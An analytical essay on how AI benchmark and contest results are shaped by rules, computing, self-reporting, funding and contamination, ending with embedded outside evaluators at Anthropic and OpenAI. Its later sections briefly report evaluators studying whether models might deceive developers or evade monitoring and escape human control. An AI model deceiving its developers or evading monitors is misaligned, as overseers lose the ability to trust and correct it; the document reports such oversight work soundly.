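At the 2025 ICPC final, teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Google's system solved ten, which Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say would have placed it second among the university teams. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran them and improved them together. OpenAI's system solved all 12, one more than the best human team. According to OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The system could run code but had no internet access.

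The two companies did not compete under identical conditions. OpenAI said it had worked under the same conditions as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. But a commenter in a discussion started by jonathanirvings on the programming site Codeforces quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Google appears to have worked under conditions closer to those of the real contest. The difference may not explain why OpenAI solved 12 problems and Google 10, but it makes those scores a poor comparison between the companies. ICPC accepted Google's solutions without validating the system behind them, much as the IMO had.

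The next ICPC final will be a later test. The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo takes second place at 2026 ICPC North America Championship* (2026) gave its dates as 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists the "2026" final for April 2027 in Dubai. Huawei is a leading sponsor and, after its IMO result, could plausibly enter an AI system.

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, has the most obvious conflict of interest. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement*, which its official account posted in July 2025, names OpenAI as both a sponsor and the developer of the AI in a "Humans vs AI" match. Entrants in the heuristic division try to find the best solution they can to an open-ended problem. OpenAI's system led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak.

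OpenAI's systems won both divisions of an AtCoder programming contest in July 2026. In the algorithm division, which asks for exact solutions, its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300. There were two problems that no human solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The organisers had offered 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first. They instead gave OpenAI two joke awards to mark humanity's surrender, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

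OpenAI's sponsorship gave AtCoder a reason to favour the company, but the contest rules left little opportunity to do so. Under AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, entrants had to wait five minutes between submissions, and the ranking shown during the contest was provisional. The final ranking was based only on each entrant's last valid submission, tested on inputs that were not used for the provisional scores. These inputs served as a held-out test set, and counting only the last submission prevented entrants from choosing their luckiest attempt afterwards. Understanding AI also reports that the organisers picked a heuristic problem designed to suit humans, which does not suggest favouritism towards the sponsor.

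OpenAI had also committed to a public result. Spectators saw it lose in 2025, and in 2026 they watched it fail for hours on the two hardest problems before it solved them. But OpenAI chose which contests to enter. It stayed out of the algorithm division in 2025, when its models weren't good enough, so readers saw no low score there.

The main inequality between OpenAI's system and the human finalists was in computing power. An OpenAI researcher said the 2026 system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small program around it that increased the computing power it used. In its ordinary long heuristic contests, AtCoder bars people from having AI automatically generate many answers and then choosing among them by score. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) also raises the possibility of separate divisions for humans alone and humans with AI. The exhibition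 shows that OpenAI's system could beat the finalists, but it doesn't show how much that cost or whether another developer's system would have done better.

### How eligibility rules change the leader

The ARC Prize offers money for progress on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. To win, entrants must publish their code, and their systems must run on Kaggle without internet access and within a fixed limit on computing.

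In the 2024 ARC Prize, a team called MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% (François Chollet, Mike Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*). That December, the organisers tested OpenAI's o3 outside the contest. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The higher score exceeded the 85% needed for the grand prize, but o3 was ineligible because it was closed and used far too much computing.

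The leader was MindsAI, the ARChitects or OpenAI, depending on the rules. The comparison with o3 is also inexact, because the organisers tested o3 on a different set of hidden puzzles. It ran on OpenAI's servers, and sending it the contest's most closely guarded puzzles would have exposed them.

The gap remained in 2025 on a harder version of the puzzles. The contest's winner scored about 24% at about 20 cents a puzzle, while a system that the startup Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30 a puzzle. A company with thousands of routine puzzles to solve might learn more from the first result, while someone asking what AI can do at any price would look at the second. The open-code rule also lets other researchers study and reuse the winning method, which they can't do with a closed model.

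### One run each

Some contests test models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't leak beforehand. In October 2025, the company Nof1 began Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had lost between about 30% and 63%.

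The profits and losses were real, but each model had only one run. Suppose a trader with no skill typically gains or loses 5% a day, which is plausible with borrowed money and volatile currencies. Over 17 days, that trader would typically end up or down about 21%. By the formula for the best of several scores, the luckiest of six such traders would gain about 26% on average. Qwen's 22% gain is therefore about what we would expect from the best of six unskilled traders.

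The heavy losses are harder to explain by luck alone, at least on these assumptions. A model that trades too often pays fees on every trade, whatever the market does. But larger or riskier bets would widen the range of results that luck could produce.

Running the contest for longer would separate skill from luck only slowly. If a model gained an average of 0.25% a day, with the same daily ups and downs, it would take about 1,600 days for its expected total gain to reach twice the typical effect of luck. Nof1 could run many copies of each model at once to see how much the model's own decisions vary, but all the copies would face the same prices, so a model that happened to favour rising currencies would look skilled in every copy until the market turned.

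## Scores that developers report for their own models

AtCoder set the rules under which OpenAI's system competed. When a developer tests its own model, it sets the rules, often after seeing how the model does. The scores depend on those rules and usually appear on launch day in a table that also lists rival models.

| Choice | How it can change the comparison |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The developer can leave out tests on which its model does badly |
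| Tasks | It can drop tasks that don't run properly on its own computers |
| Attempts | It can count one answer, the best of several or the most common |
| Computing power | It can let the model reason for longer |
| Tools | It can allow web search or let the model run code |
| Rivals' settings | It can copy rivals' scores from tests run under other conditions |

None of these choices is dishonest in itself. A customer who plans to give a model web search wants to know how well it works with web search. But a reader can easily mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference between models.

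Even the number of tasks can vary. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own infrastructure. OpenAI has reportedly used 477. A model that repaired 75% of those 477 would score between 72% and 76% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23. That difference is too small to make a weak model look strong, but it could change the order of two models with close scores.

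### Several attempts at the same task

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If it answers eight times, its score depends heavily on how those attempts are counted.

| What counts as success | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight answers is right | 1 − 0.1⁸ | 99.999999% |
| At least five of eight are right | Sum of the chances of 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 99.5% |
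| A single answer is right | 0.9 | 90% |
| All eight are right | 0.9⁸ | 43% |

The first rule suits a mathematician with proof-checking software, who can run a model eight times and keep any valid proof. The last rule should matter more to a company that lets a model issue refunds unsupervised, because every mistake costs the company money.

In practice, a model's attempts at the same question are rarely independent. A model that always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the rest would score 90% under every scoring rule. A tester has to ask the same questions repeatedly to measure how consistent a model is.

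*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly on every one of four attempts, the same five averaged 86%.

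The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. It got all 16 answers right in 92% of the groups, compared with the roughly 70% expected if its errors had been independent, because it made most of its errors on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less predictable. It scored 69% on a single try, 84% if at least one of four answers had to be right and 53% if all four did.

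A developer can therefore make a gap look large or small by choosing which measure to report. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure. Anthropic could truthfully quote the first figure and OpenAI the second.

Another way to use several attempts is to submit the most common answer. This helps when a model's wrong answers vary. If the model gets a problem right 40% of the time and rarely repeats a mistake, the right answer will almost always be the most common one in 64 attempts. But if it gives the same wrong answer half the time, the most common answer will usually be wrong.

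xAI used such a vote in February 2025 to promote its Grok 3 models with results on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing 64-attempt scores with a score of 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had not had the same advantage.

| Model | Most common of 64 answers | Single attempt |
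|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 93.3 | 77.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 90.8 | 82 |

Both Grok models beat o3-mini only when a vote over 64 of their attempts was compared with a single o3-mini attempt. The voted scores were real results, since voting doesn't require anyone to know the right answer and a customer could do the same by paying for 64 attempts. But xAI also published the models' single-attempt scores, and both were lower than o3-mini's.

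### Effort, tools and the scores of rivals

A model's score can also depend on its reasoning effort. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed their strictest test on 80.5% of groups at high effort and 63.1% at low effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 73.7% at its maximum setting. Either model could therefore rank above the other in a table, depending on which Gemini score was included. Other models' scores hardly changed with effort, so readers can't apply a standard correction.

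Access to tools can also affect a model's score. When xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025, it tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Scientific American reports a score of 25.4% for the model "on its own". A score achieved with web search would depend less on what the model learned in training, because it could look up facts.

Comparisons with rivals are harder to get right because the developer may not have tested the rival models itself. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. In only eight, they reran the rival models under one setup, as Mistral did for its 7B model. Eight of the 40 reports included a test by a third party.

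Even a multiple-choice test has no standard setup. Epoch AI compared several widely used testing programs and found that they gave models different instructions for the same test and used different default levels of randomness. These settings can affect a score, but reports that copy the score usually omit them.

Such comparisons can be unstable. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the launch page for OpenAI's Astra model, announced in September 2026, and found that rivals' scores had changed within hours. The excerpted figures are for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently on the same test.

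| Time | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 87.8% | 83% |
| 3 September, 5:17 p.m. | 78% | 80.5% |
| 4 September | 83% | 83% |

Anthropic's model was ahead, then behind, then level. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the ARC puzzles, rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% on the live page. OpenAI said it always verifies results before publishing and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. It also pointed out that the benchmark's creator had independently measured 99.9%. These may all have been honest corrections, since the rivals' scores moved in both directions, but a reader who saved the page on the first afternoon could have ended up with the wrong ranking.

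xAI was more generous to its competitors when it released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, xAI compared four models on ten benchmarks and used the best self-reported or public score it could find for each rival. Seven of the ten top scores belonged to competitors. A developer that publishes such a table gives up some publicity, so its claims about the other three tests are easier to believe.

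### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

The best-documented dispute over a developer's own score concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days to solve. When Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, leading models could solve less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its unreleased o3 model had solved just over 25%.

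OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, when it disclosed the funding in its paper. It still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. That became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about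 the connection to OpenAI.

Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. The contract doesn't excuse all of Epoch AI's silence, because the organisation acknowledges that it could have told contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. An OpenAI researcher, Nat McAleese, went further, saying the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders couldn't check either statement. The holdout set would have helped, but it wasn't finished when OpenAI announced its score, and the project's lead said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had run its own test of the model.

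The holdout set was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so it couldn't simply train a model on the answers, though it could have paid mathematicians to work them out. A set this small can reveal cheating only if the cheating changes scores a lot. If a model solved about a quarter of the problems overall, its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

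When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group offers three innocent explanations for differences between its results and OpenAI's:

- OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the program around a model that lets it run code and plan its work.
- OpenAI may have given the model more computing power.
- OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

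The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Solving 25% of the 180 problems means solving 45. If the 290 included all of those 180, the same model would have scored at least 15.5% even if it failed every new problem. Extra computing power is a more plausible cause. Epoch AI later found that models were increasingly hitting its limit on how much text they could process per problem, and raised the limit tenfold in November 2025.

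The two tests may also have used different models. ARC Prize distinguishes the o3-preview model it tested in December 2024, with nearly the maximum computing power, from the o3 that OpenAI later released. If OpenAI used the preview for FrontierMath too, its score could be accurate but of little use for judging the product customers could buy, much like the experimental Maverick's score on Arena.

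The low score for the released model is some evidence that OpenAI hadn't trained it on the solutions, since a model that had memorised them should have scored well no matter who tested it. But OpenAI could still have gained subtler advantages by using the problems to compare versions of its models or to decide what kinds of mathematics to train them on.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page.

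The group funded a later benchmark differently. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a grant from Schmidt Sciences supported its collection of unsolved problems from research mathematics. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but it has committed to doing so uniformly and never exclusively. Buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem. The published terms don't mention a duty to report failures, so outsiders may not learn how many attempts came before a success. This omission matters less than it would on an ordinary test, because solving an open problem is an achievement after any number of attempts.

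Epoch AI has also published a poor result for a paying developer. In July 2025, xAI paid it to test Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems and supplied computing credits. Grok 4 scored 2%. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes results regardless of performance. Connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems, but Grok 4 would have scored only 19% even if it had solved all eight.

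Disclosing the funding did not fix the errors in the benchmark's problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42% and reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that scores rose after the correction but the ranking stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore lowered all the models' scores without giving any model an obvious advantage.

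### Do developers lead their own benchmarks?

A developer that builds a benchmark knows the questions before anyone else and decides what counts as a good answer. In three prominent cases, a competitor's model still ranked first.

| Benchmark | Who built or paid for it | Leader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI built it from an academic benchmark | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 |
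| FrontierMath, hardest problems | OpenAI paid Epoch AI | Anthropic's Fable 5 | June 2026 |
| Humanity's First Exam | Google built it | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 |

Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 4.5's score as 80.9%, which matches the best result OpenAI cites. Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, according to Digital Applied.

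These cases show that building or funding a benchmark doesn't guarantee first place, but they can't show how often it helps, because a developer may never publish a benchmark on which its own model does badly. A developer could also gain several points from inside knowledge of the benchmark and still finish second.

A test maker's choices can accidentally favour a competitor. For Humanity's First Exam, Google's researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had got wrong. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Questions that Google's or Anthropic's models get wrong therefore had more chances to be included, which may have made the test slightly easier for OpenAI's later models. Kelly and colleagues don't measure this effect, and OpenAI's models may simply be more reliable.

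The researchers did check some of their other choices. A Google model graded the answers, so they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. They counted refusals to answer as failures. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points. Counting refusals and technical failures as correct would have swapped the ranks of only three pairs of neighbouring models.

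### Self-reported and independent scores

Outsiders can test a developer's claim by running the same benchmark on the released model. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
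| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral's figure came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. The other seven developers reported scores averaging 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

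The significance test could easily have missed a small exaggeration. For any one model, the two scores had to differ by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Much of that margin seems to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, but both scores came from the same questions, so comparing them question by question would have been more sensitive. Six of the seven self-reported scores were also the higher of the two, which hints at a slight upward bias.

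Larger gaps do occur on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings, but it couldn't identify the exact cause because the people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts and other settings.

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) made a broader comparison and found a larger average difference. It compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores, each pair for the same model on the same benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship programme behind the project, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 6.6 points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

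This estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, partly because only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that Donahue used language models to match the names of models and tests, and sometimes to judge whether two tests used the same method. An audit of the project listed 27 problems, including a bias towards versions of models that reason before answering. *How We Built This* also describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

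Both studies point in the same direction. Developers could produce a gap of this size without inventing any scores. Suppose a developer tries five prompts whose scores typically vary by 3 points. Reporting only the best score would add about 3.5 points on average.

Independent scores can also be too low. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, connection errors repeatedly stopped the model from completing ten of the 290 problems. Epoch marked those problems as wrong, which could have lowered the model's score by up to 3 points. An outside evaluator may also use settings that the developer knows to be poor, and then the developer's higher score describes the model better.

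A reader can reduce the problem by comparing self-reported scores only with each other, and independent scores likewise. Mixing the two can make a model appear to lead when it doesn't. Donahue puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the measure, so a 5-point difference in reporting could account for most of it or hide it.

### Why developers' own tests are still useful

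A developer can test a model months before outsiders get access, while there is still time to fix a fault or delay the release. The developer also knows which settings the model needs. When Epoch AI had trouble testing Grok 4, it relied on xAI's advice about how long the model's answers should be.

Developers sometimes publish results that hurt their own interests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had introduced in August 2024, and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests were faulty, and models had seen some of the answers.

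To create the benchmark, OpenAI had hired engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. For the new audit, it chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name did not appear in the instructions, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had chosen another name.

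That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%, about three points above the best published score of 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in tasks that a model could hardly solve by skill alone.

OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's later release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI could read this reasoning in full, which outsiders usually can't. It then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three reproduced details they could only have learned in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced part of a task and its solution when given only the task's identification number.

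OpenAI had something to gain from abandoning the benchmark, because Anthropic's model was leading at the time. But OpenAI implicated its own model as well and published specific examples that others can check. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark as flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less evidence of leaked answers. Clauday notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on the old test and 45.9% on the new one, and concludes that half of its apparent skill came from leaked answers. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the new tasks may also be harder. Measuring the effect of leakage would require two equally difficult sets of tasks, only one of which the model had seen.

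The audit came 18 months after OpenAI introduced the benchmark, and developers had used its scores to promote models throughout that time. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that coding leaderboards should routinely publish such checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Buyers could then see how much of a model's lead remains without the doubtful tasks.

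## Rules and oversight for evaluators

Coding leaderboards can ignore Ganhotra's advice. Most rules in AI evaluation are also voluntary, because a platform or developer writes them for itself and can change them, as Arena did between April and October 2026. But some developers have signed contracts with outside evaluators, industry groups have published standards, and lawmakers have drafted bills. These arrangements differ mainly in who pays the evaluator, who picks it, what it may see, who can block or edit its findings, and who checks the evaluator.

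### Evaluators inside the companies

The most detailed contracts cover embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices. These evaluators mostly study risks, such as whether a model might deceive its developer, rather than rank products. But like anyone who scores an unreleased model, they rely on access controlled by the developer, which has an interest in the result.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want to work inside AI companies. Until recently, they often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release, which was too late to catch problems that arose during training or while the company was using the model internally.

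In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access close to that of its own risk-assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

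The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Evaluators on the lowest tier see only what a narrow study requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more, need no approval, and may say publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. METR, on the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access, though Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

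According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, although Anthropic's own announcement says the money should come from a shared fund or from governments. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two business reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

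OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Two months earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of what was promised.

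Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They must request any further access, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can't publish results for internal-only models. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

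Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential.

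METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks more like contract work than evaluation. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale would give an evaluator a reason to please the buyer, though refusing one is some evidence of independence.

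| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's other evaluators | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR took no fee for its autumn 2026 assessment, but had free use of models | Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing |
| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrower | A separate scope for each project |
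| Who can block or edit findings | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories but has no veto | On the lowest tier, Anthropic can block publication | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Who checks the evaluator | No outside body | No outside body | No outside body |

The last row is the weakest in all three columns. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, but the company being assessed wrote them.

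Publication delays also need oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole, which criminals could exploit. It would be much harder to justify for an inflated benchmark score, because a correction six weeks after launch would reach far fewer people than one at launch.

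### What METR was able to publish

METR has already published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An October review, written while Anthropic still had a veto, found that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, rather than because the safeguards were good. It also criticised one of Anthropic's benchmarks as a poor guide to whether a model could evade monitoring. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review.

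Anthropic redacted much more from a second November publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. The terms of this assessment let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October. The work had begun in August, before that announcement.

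METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than an unexplained gap because readers at least know which conclusions to take on trust, though they still can't check them.

The assessment also bears on ordinary benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The eleven-week assessment inside one company did not settle which explanation was right, and perhaps couldn't have, since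 the second depends on what other companies do.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all, because it has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself disclosed those ties and said that it shares a building with some of these employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic shows that it is willing to criticise the company, but doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can withdraw its access.

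Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor normally checks a company's claims against settled standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that more researchers can work out what it means. Anthropic replies to this kind of demand in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of the evidence would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. This argument has some force for details of training or dangerous capabilities but much less for product rankings, because a developer gives away little about its research by disclosing how many times it ran a public test and with what settings.

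### Standards without penalties

Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. If every evaluator reported its terms in the same format, readers could quickly see which ones worked freely and which needed the developer's permission to publish. The standard can't make a developer offer good terms, but an evaluator might find it easier to refuse bad ones if its competitors refused them too.

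Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI works on how audits should be done but doesn't conduct them. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest roughly matches the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support a treaty between countries. A common scale would stop companies from using the word "audited" for both a week of testing and a full investigation.

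The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses benchmark scores more directly in its draft guidance of January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers how to choose a test, run it and report the results. Fuller reporting might have let Epoch AI explain why its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed so much from Anthropic's. But the guidance is voluntary, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

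### How the computer industry polices its benchmarks

Database companies had similar arguments in the 1980s, when each published speed tests under its own conditions. In 1988 a group of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to agree on common tests. Before a company can publish a TPC result, an auditor certified by the council must check it. The company must also publish a full description of the system, including the price, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result. If a challenge succeeds, the council can withdraw its approval.

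The company being tested pays the auditor, as in the issuer-pays model for credit ratings. Two features make it safer. The auditor needs the council's certification to stay in business, and competitors, who have an incentive to find mistakes, can read the full description.

The council also had to deal with products tuned to its tests. According to Kim Shanley's *History and Overview of the TPC* (1998), a consulting firm accused Oracle in 1993 of adding a feature to its database only to raise its benchmark score, which Oracle denied. The council later banned "benchmark specials", features that improve a test result but are of little use to real customers. The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick might well have broken a rule like this.

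In 2009 the council fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising that its system was faster than IBM's before it had an approved result to support the claim. The fine was tiny compared with Oracle's revenue of about $23 billion that year, so having to withdraw the advertisement was probably the greater penalty.

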